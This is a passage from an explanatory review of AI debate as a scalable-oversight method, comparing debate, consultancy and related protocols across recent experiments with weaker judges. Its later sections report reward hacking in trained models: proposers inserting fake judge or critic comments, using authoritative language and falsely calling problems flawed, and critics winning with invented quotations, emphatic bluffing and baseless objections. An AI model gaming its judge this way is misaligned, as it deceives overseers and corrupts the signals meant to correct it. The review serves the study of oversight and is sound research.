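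The 84% figure comes from the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro was the speaker and four models served as judges. The experiment used nine sets of 128 questions each. In six sets, including those on mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge could see everything the speaker saw.

When sides were assigned, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every type of task. Debate compared much less favourably with direct answering, and the evidence that it helps is weak. On the five text-only datasets that hid nothing from the judge, only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, did better after a debate than when answering directly, and its gain was modest (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

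Kenton and colleagues then looked only at the conversations in which the speaker argued for its own answer. When judges couldn't see the source text, they were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. When judges could see everything, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either, and weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy.

The errors followed the same pattern as in the table above. Judges believed an open consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so their verdicts were weak evidence of which answer was correct. After an open debate, they accepted slightly fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. Judges were also less likely to catch a consultant defending a wrong answer when it had chosen that answer itself than when it had been told to defend it, probably because the questions that a strong model gets wrong are harder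 than average.

The first version of these results understated the accuracy of open consultancy because the code used the weak judge's answers, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. Kenton and colleagues published corrected figures in July 2024.

### Trusting the speaker's choice

In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposed taking the side the lone speaker chooses as the answer, rather than the judge's verdict. The developer uses the judge's verdicts only during training, to teach the speaker to choose a side and convince the judge. If the true answer is easier to argue for, even a speaker who doesn't care about the truth learns to choose it.

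Roger argued that one-sided justification can work better than debate if the speaker can't predict exactly what will convince the judge. Suppose the best argument for the true answer has an average convincingness of 0.1, and the best argument for the false one has an average of −0.1. Each varies from question to question along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A judge who compares the two arguments in a debate picks the true answer only 56% of the time. A speaker who knows just the averages always argues for the true answer, because he is more likely to convince the judge of it. If he could predict the convincingness of each argument exactly, he would choose the more convincing one, and so would argue for the true answer only 56% of the time.

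An open consultant, who can choose his side, also has a reason to work out the answer first. If a mathematical claim depends on a long calculation, a debater with an assigned side risks proving his opponent right by doing the calculation during the debate. The consultant can do the calculation and then defend the result.

Khan, who led one of the story experiments, objected that a true answer may not be easier to defend when nobody replies. He said he could write one plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who isn't an expert might accept either one on its own. In a debate, the judge has to compare them. Roger's toy model assumes that placing the arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing each one is, which Roger acknowledged was somewhat unrealistic.

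The experiment by Kenton and colleagues doesn't settle the disagreement, because they didn't train the speakers to persuade. Roger, commenting on their results, described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, which can't catch the model's own mistakes. It is therefore most useful when the speaker knows the answer and might lie about it.

### A critic who may agree

In the experiments Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026, the critic may agree with the proposer's solution, which the second speaker in the 2024 open debates could not do. The critic first says whether the solution is correct and why, and then the proposer and critic both make further speeches. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

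The experiments used 976 programming problems, where a correct program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A solution is correct only if every cell is right.

The table gives macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores on correct and wrong answers. The last column is the critic's own score, calculated from the counts in the paper.

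| Speakers / judge | Task | Judge, solution alone | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.856 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.731 |
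| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.735 |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for the first three pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. Elasky and colleagues give the range as 7 to 16 points because the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7 when the judge had a simpler prompt. The two gains on puzzles are uncertain because there were only 120 puzzles. For the Opus pairing, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 26 points. The two null results rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

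A judge can benefit from debate even if it could rarely solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. After a debate, Flash misjudged only 8.3% of Pro's solutions.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) addressed the concern that macro-F1 itself favours debate. Judges tend to agree more often after a consultancy, which can lower their macro-F1 even if their verdicts are no less informative. This effect was small. On the code problems, the larger Qwen judge accepted 79% of solutions after a debate and 86% after a consultancy. Judges who accepted solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of one point. Debate also significantly raised plain accuracy for the three pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points.

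### Fewer false acceptances

Debate improved on consultancy mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. Each cell below shows false acceptances, then false rejections, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
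| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

On the puzzles, the proposer's explanation helped judges recognise correct grids they would otherwise have rejected, but it also led them to accept more wrong ones. When a critic also took part, the judges kept most of this benefit and accepted far fewer wrong grids.

Opus 4.5, however, accepted slightly more wrong solutions after a debate than when it saw only the solution. Its improvement over that baseline came entirely from rejecting fewer correct solutions. The judges that benefited from debate still missed many errors. After a debate, Qwen3.5-35B accepted about a third of the wrong programs, and Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong grids.

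One programming problem shows how a critique can help. The program has to build a tree of *n* connected points whose branch sizes add up to a given number *s*, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program treated *s* as too small only if it was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge checked the program against the examples in the problem statement, found that they all worked, and accepted it.

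As in the cross-examination of a circuit, the critic showed the judge where to look, here by pointing out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. The judge derived this for itself and then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, a case that neither speaker had run. The program claimed to have built a tree with a sum of 3, but the smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

### When the critique is useful

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that benefited and those that didn't. First, in the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was when it saw the solution alone, by 12 to 20 points of macro-F1. In the Qwen pairing with the smaller judge, the two were about equal, and gpt-oss-20B was better than its critic, so these critics were poorly placed to correct their judges' mistakes.

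In all five pairings, the speaker model was better at checking solutions than at writing them. Debate still failed in two of the pairings, so this advantage wasn't enough to make debate work.

The second difference was whether the judge checked what the critic said. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of transcripts and recorded how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked for themselves, for example by tracing the program.

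| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Solution and first critique only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The last two judges checked less when a critic was present and often just summarised what the speakers had said. In one case, a critic correctly warned that a program would fail for *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the program treated this case separately and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

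No person checked the reviewer's labels, but the drops are too large to come from small labelling errors. The more serious problem is that both unsuccessful pairings had a poor critic and a judge that didn't check. We therefore can't tell whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a careful judge would gain anything from a poor critic. With only five pairings, the explanation is a hypothesis that fits the results.

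Elasky and colleagues later found signs that even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic's conclusion. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But the judges' scores after a debate were within about three points of the critics' scores. A developer could have got nearly the same results by skipping the judge and using the critic's verdict, as long as the critic was trying to be right.

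A test with a stronger judge supports the first condition. Elasky and colleagues reused the debates and consultancies from the larger Qwen pairing, but replaced the judge with the model that had played the speakers. They also tried both judges with a simpler prompt, without the instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to verify the program independently.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
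|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

With the stronger judge, scores rose after a consultancy but hardly changed after a debate. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the weaker judge worse at evaluating one-sided arguments. But the simpler prompt isn't always better, since it lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores under every protocol.

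The extra computation from a second speaker doesn't seem to explain the gain. When the larger Qwen pairing used two independent consultants, the judge's score rose by only 2 points, which wasn't significant. For the smaller pairing, the score fell by nearly 6 points.

### Why removing the rebuttals changed nothing

In a shorter version of the debate, the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first assessment. The three successful pairings scored 0.896, 0.761 and 0.846, all within 0.013 of their scores in the full debate. The judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of the problems.

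The critic read the solution before assessing it, so the shorter version still contains an argument and a reply, like the sequential debate in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. The result therefore suggests only that the judges gained nothing from further replies, not that replies are useless. If the first critique identifies the flaw, the judge can check it straight away.

The later speeches didn't reliably correct bad critiques either. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called the solution wrong. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its claim without rereading the grid. Rebuttals did change the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, moving 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but with no overall improvement.

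Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three, or between simultaneous and sequential speeches. With the larger Qwen pairing, the shorter version costs about 2 cents per programming problem, compared with 6 cents for the full debate. Rebuttals could still matter in training, where speakers may learn to use them better.

### Mathematics problems

The May experiments left out mathematics because it is usually graded only on the final answer, so a critic who objects to faulty reasoning can be marked wrong when the proposer still reached the right number. In June, Elasky and colleagues added three collections of competition problems after correcting many of the official answers in one of them. They tested each pairing on between 721 and 745 problems.

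| Speakers / judge | Solution alone | Solution and first critique | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate was better than consultancy for all three pairings, and plain accuracy rose significantly for the first two, by 2.5 and 5.0 percentage points. The gpt-oss judge benefited here but not on code, so whether debate helps depends on the task as well as the models.

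However, showing judges the solution alone gave a higher score than full debate for two of the three pairings, though only by 0.4 points for gpt-oss. Only the larger Qwen pairing clearly gained from having a critic. Consultancy scored lower than the solution alone for all three pairings, because the proposer's defence persuaded judges to accept more wrong answers. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy on these problems therefore came from avoiding the harm of a one-sided defence.

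The choice of problems also matters. Elasky and colleagues tried many other collections and dropped those that had become too easy or had unreliable answers. In an early experiment with one of these, BigCodeBench, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the programs marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw the program alone. Elasky and colleagues attributed this to faulty tests and unclear instructions, and an automated review later found problems in 57% of the tasks. In one task, the test required three files with the same name, which ordinary file systems don't allow, so it failed every correct program.

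### Is the critic an opponent?

A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the protocol is just a grader with extra steps. The prompts support this description because they call the exchange a collaborative review and tell the critic that both participants can win if the solution is correct and the critic agrees.

Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates aren't adversarial. They chose this form because a critic forced to attack correct solutions would be at the same kind of disadvantage as a consultant forced to defend wrong ones. They plan to test a zero-sum version.

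Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different uses of debate. The experiments show that one critique can help a developer who has a reliable critic and wants better labels. They don't show what happens when the critic gains by misleading the judge. The critics objected to correct solutions in only 1% to 2% of the puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. A critic who gains from every rejection would have a reason to object far more often.

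Some judges might not notice a critic's mistake. In one of the programming problems, a critic traced a correct program, left out a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. A judge who can't run the program would find this error hard to spot. The critic and judge also came from the same family of models in every pairing, so they may miss the same mistakes.

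### Looking for the point of disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more cooperative format than one that only lets the critic agree. Two models discuss a difficult question until they agree, for up to five turns. In each turn, both identify the main point on which their arguments differ, reconsider it, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and gives a verdict. In the standard debates used for comparison, each model has to defend its first answer throughout.

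The July 2026 study used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two speakers initially disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker than the speakers.

| Protocol | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
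| Judge hears both speakers separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better speaker's first answer, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges did far better with either kind of discussion than alone. But with standard debate they scored no better than 50%, which they could have achieved by picking a speaker at random, because one of the two was always right. Judges did better when the speakers made their cases separately, without replying to each other. Standard debate beat this arrangement in only four of the 12 combinations of speakers, judge and question set.

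Disagreement resolution averaged 62.1%, the highest of the protocols with a judge, mostly because of the second pair of speakers. When the speakers were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, hearing them separately worked better. A developer would do better than disagreement resolution's average by always trusting the better speaker, which would give 64.6%, but would first have to know which speaker was better.

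The judge also had little influence on the result. The speakers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so nearly all the remaining mistakes occurred when the speaker with the right answer gave it up. For the first pair of speakers, Jiang and colleagues grouped the judges by ability. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group, but debate was about 3 points better for the two stronger groups.

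The protocol depends on speakers wanting to find the truth, an assumption Jiang and colleagues state openly. A speaker who wanted a wrong answer to win could refuse to change his answer and wait for the other to give in. A judge who almost always accepts the agreed answer wouldn't stop him.

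## What happens when the speakers are trained to win?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most later experiments used speakers that did not change in response to the judge's verdicts. In training, a developer rewards a speaker each time it wins a verdict, over thousands of questions. The speaker can then learn which arguments persuade that judge, whether or not they are sound.

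Suppose a proposer writes solutions to 100 maths problems and gets 70 right. The judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 9 of the wrong ones, so the proposer's average reward is 0.72. If the proposer learns to solve five more problems, its reward rises to 0.75. If it learns a phrase that makes the judge accept 94 of the 100 solutions, its reward rises to 0.94. From then on, a wrong solution earns almost as much as a correct one, so the proposer has little incentive to get better at maths.

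A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution would gain by exposing a phrase that persuades the judge without supporting the solution. But the critic argues before the same judge and can look for such phrases too. Debate therefore makes training more reliable only if pointing out real flaws works better for the critic than bluffing.

### Trained speakers in story debates

Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to show that judges can become more accurate as speakers train to win (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They used the same kind of story questions as Michael and colleagues, assigned each speaker a side, and had the speakers give two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The speakers were copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B. For each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers trained it to prefer the one that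 left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

The researchers trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

During training, the debaters' estimated win rate against debaters from other training stages rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more persuasive, winning about half of their verdicts instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

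Arnesen and colleagues also tried two stronger forms of consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer. The figures in the table are averages over the stages of training.

| What the judge hears | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, in one transcript | 75% |
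| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one consultant. Hearing both sides, from speakers who hadn't seen each other's case, accounted for seven of those points. Replies accounted for at most the other two, and perhaps none, because judges were just as accurate after one-round debates with no replies.

Having an opponent may have mattered more during training. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted less, though the trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. The debaters who did best with the trained judge also did best with GPT-4o, which had played no part in their training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks specific to one judge.

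This experiment couldn't show whether training makes a speaker's own answers more accurate, because the experimenters assigned the answers.

### Training a proposer and a critic together

In the August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer chooses its own answer, so training can change how often it is right. The researchers used competition-style maths problems with known answers. In debate training, they used these answers only to measure the results, since a developer who had them wouldn't need a judge. Each debate worked as follows:

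1. The proposer reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
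5. The training algorithm makes solutions and critiques that earned more reward more likely.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained and could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The speaker model started slightly below that score but soon passed it.

For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer whose judge read the solution alone, and another whose reward depended on the true answers.

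| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the frozen judge and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%. They acknowledge that this overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate is also based on only three runs without a critic and four with one.

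The results after the peak matter more in practice, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and stop training there. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed near its peak.

Debate training was also slower, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The slower pace may itself have delayed some of the reward hacking.

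### How reward hacking affects the judge

Kenton and colleagues measured reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient during training. If *CA* and *CR* are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and *WA* and *WR* are the same numbers for wrong solutions, the coefficient is

(*CA* × *WR* − *WA* × *CR*) / √[(*CA* + *WA*)(*CA* + *CR*)(*WR* + *WA*)(*WR* + *CR*)].

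It is positive when the judge accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. The table continues the example of the 100 maths problems.

| | Before training | Proposer has learned a trick | Critic has learned a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 | 67 | 7 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 7 | 3 | 63 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 21 | 3 | 29 |
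| Proposer's average reward | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The coefficient falls when either speaker misleads the judge, while the proposer's reward rises if the proposer does the misleading and falls if the critic does. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily when the judge read only the solution, but stayed stable for much longer when the judge also read a critique.

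The lone proposer used crude tricks. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions, used authoritative language, and declared some problems flawed. The fake comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A proposer trained with a critic didn't start writing the fake comments, but it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

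Another experiment suggests why proposers learn tricks so readily. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer that learned from true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the one that learned from the judge lost less of its ability to win the judge's approval. This is probably because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, whereas a mathematical method may help with only a few.

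### When the critic misleads the judge

In early tests without a word limit, the critic's speeches kept getting longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour long critiques whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will normally lead to this unless the rules restrict the speakers.

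Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words solved the problem. The critic received less reward if it wrote more. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. Even 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle mistake.

Even with the limit, the critic often tried to win by emphasis, using bold type and capital letters and insisting that the judge had to reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw. It also pointed out steps the proposer had skipped and raised minor objections to the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real.

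Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but almost never later, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution. It ended up behaving like a critic instructed to make the strongest case against every solution.

Rewards had a better effect on the proposer, which learned to ignore a prompt telling it to give wrong answers. It reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

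The critic's advantage has been attributed to the order of speeches, because the critic can adapt to a solution the proposer has already written. In the five-aspect model, the best persuasion rule limits this advantage by specifying which replies can defeat each opening. A frozen language model follows no such rule, and a word limit is a crude substitute for one.

Kenton and colleagues tolerate some misleading critiques because, after training, they keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. On this view, a misleading critique does harm only if it makes the proposer's solutions worse.

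The results of an experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) fit this view. Kenton and colleagues describe the experiment as similar to their own, with maths problems, a weaker judge and a proposer trained with a critic. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with baseless objections.

In the table's example, both happen at once. After the critic has learned its trick, the judge rejects 63 of the 70 correct solutions. It accepts the other 10%, but only 3% of the wrong solutions, so the proposer still gains by being right. But the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 60 percentage points to about seven. If it disappeared, the proposer would learn nothing useful from the verdicts.

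### Do extra rounds help?

Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the proposer answer the critique when they used the standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This weaker judge remained most reliable when the proposer could reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. When the proposer could reply, it became almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critique.

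The critic learned to deceive the weakened judge by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. A reply lets the proposer correct such claims, although here the proposer also used capital letters and made accusations. Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no overall difference with untrained speakers, but untrained critics have less incentive to mislead the judge.

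*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied extra rounds without the expense of training the speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the resulting debates. Picking the solution out of ten that wins most easily imitates the pressure to win in training, and picking the most damaging critique does the same for the critic.

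The study used 28 problems from three areas: programming, visual puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The effect of picking winners depended on the area:

- In programming, solutions that scored higher with the judge alone were less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply raised accuracy further.
- On the puzzles, picking winners raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, and a reply raised it further.
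- In the Lean proofs, a critic reduced the judge's mistakes, but a reply made the results worse.

Giving the proposer more room to think didn't explain the gains in programming and on the puzzles, but it helped more than debate did on the Lean proofs.

Choosing the strongest critiques made almost no difference to accuracy on average. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mostly because averaging over them gave a more reliable score. But the study used too few problems to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

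The judge's score for one programming solution depended on the strength of the critique. The program had to calculate the average number of moves a random walker needs to visit every point on a star-shaped network with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer guessed a formula that happened to fit the problem's first example. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found that the formula seemed to match each time, which left the judge's score at 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4, and the judge's score fell to 0.

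The right answer is 5, because the walker reaches one end in one move and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The critic had therefore found a case that exposed the program's mistake, but its own calculation was also wrong, and the judge didn't notice. If the formula had given 5, the same faulty calculation could have persuaded the judge to reject a correct program.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debaters

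In prover-estimator debate, the critic estimates how likely each part of the proposer's claim is to be true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to debate this way using questions about long stories. A stronger model checked the last part of the claim and provided the training labels.

Neither speaker learned much. After each round of debates, the researchers trained the critic to match its estimates to the labels, but the estimates did not steadily improve, and the critic's average accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer still behaved much like the original model, and its average reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate, the parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the critic gave nearly every part a probability close to 50%.

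Guan and Hou conclude that the failure was structural, because a game can reward honesty in theory without giving a model a practical way to learn it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. Most of it used a model with only one billion parameters, which struggled to divide a claim sensibly. They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, but training the largest for 120 steps took four days. The debates were short, and none of them tested the hidden flaws that the protocol is meant to handle.

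The theorem assumes that the proposer can divide a claim into relevant parts and that the critic can give reasonable estimates. So a developer would have to teach both skills before rewards for winning could have the intended effect.

### Why do the results differ?

The results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Arnesen and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts, while Wells and colleagues mainly looked at the proposer's answers, which can improve even as the judge makes more mistakes. Some false rejections are tolerable for a developer who wants a better model, but not for someone who relies on the verdict itself, for example to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

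Task difficulty may also matter. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training. To leave room for improvement, Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions and has little room to think will find few real flaws, so bluffing may be its best option. But Kenton and colleagues' critic also misled the judge when it could write at length, so their word limits may explain as much of the difference as their harder problems do.

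The results conflict most clearly on whether the critic has to learn. In the Arcadia study, an ordinary critic did about as well as one chosen for its strength. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, training a proposer against a frozen critic worked no better than training it with no critic. The results may differ because picking the best of ten solutions applies much less pressure than a full training run. It also treats each problem separately, so the proposer can't learn a trick that works on a frozen critic every time. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running both methods on the same problems.

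Critics may also be limited by how hard the judge is to persuade. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic to learn from. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer.

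Showing the judge a second case doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues also trained a proposer by having the judge pick the better of two solutions, with no critic, and the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster than before. In the story debates, by contrast, putting two consultants' separate cases in one transcript gave most of the benefit. Those consultants defended different answers with quotations from the story, whereas two solutions by the same proposer may have the same answer or use the same tricks.

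Debate may mainly protect judges who can't learn from their mistakes. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tests this with a version of the 2018 pixel experiment. The judge sees four of an image's 36 squares. A program replaces the trained speakers and picks squares to win the judge over. The researchers can vary how strongly it optimizes, from random choices to the best possible ones.

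With a frozen judge, the consultant's answers became less accurate as its play got stronger, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Accuracy in debates changed little, so debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate when the speakers played at their strongest. But the consultant was most accurate when it chose squares roughly at random, and debate never exceeded that accuracy by more than 2.9 points. The opponent therefore mostly prevented the loss of accuracy and added little information.

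This advantage disappeared when the researchers kept training the judge on the squares that speakers chose. On handwritten digits, the speaker's answer was right 94.4% of the time under consultancy and between 93.4% and 94.1% in two-turn debates. The judge had learned to accept the speaker's claim in most cases, but it still rejected enough false claims that speakers did better by being honest.

These speakers could only reveal squares, so they couldn't explain anything or expose an error in an argument. The judge also learned from the true labels, which a developer won't have for the questions that are hardest to check. A developer who can't correct the judge on those questions is closer to the case of the frozen judge, where an opponent made the most difference.
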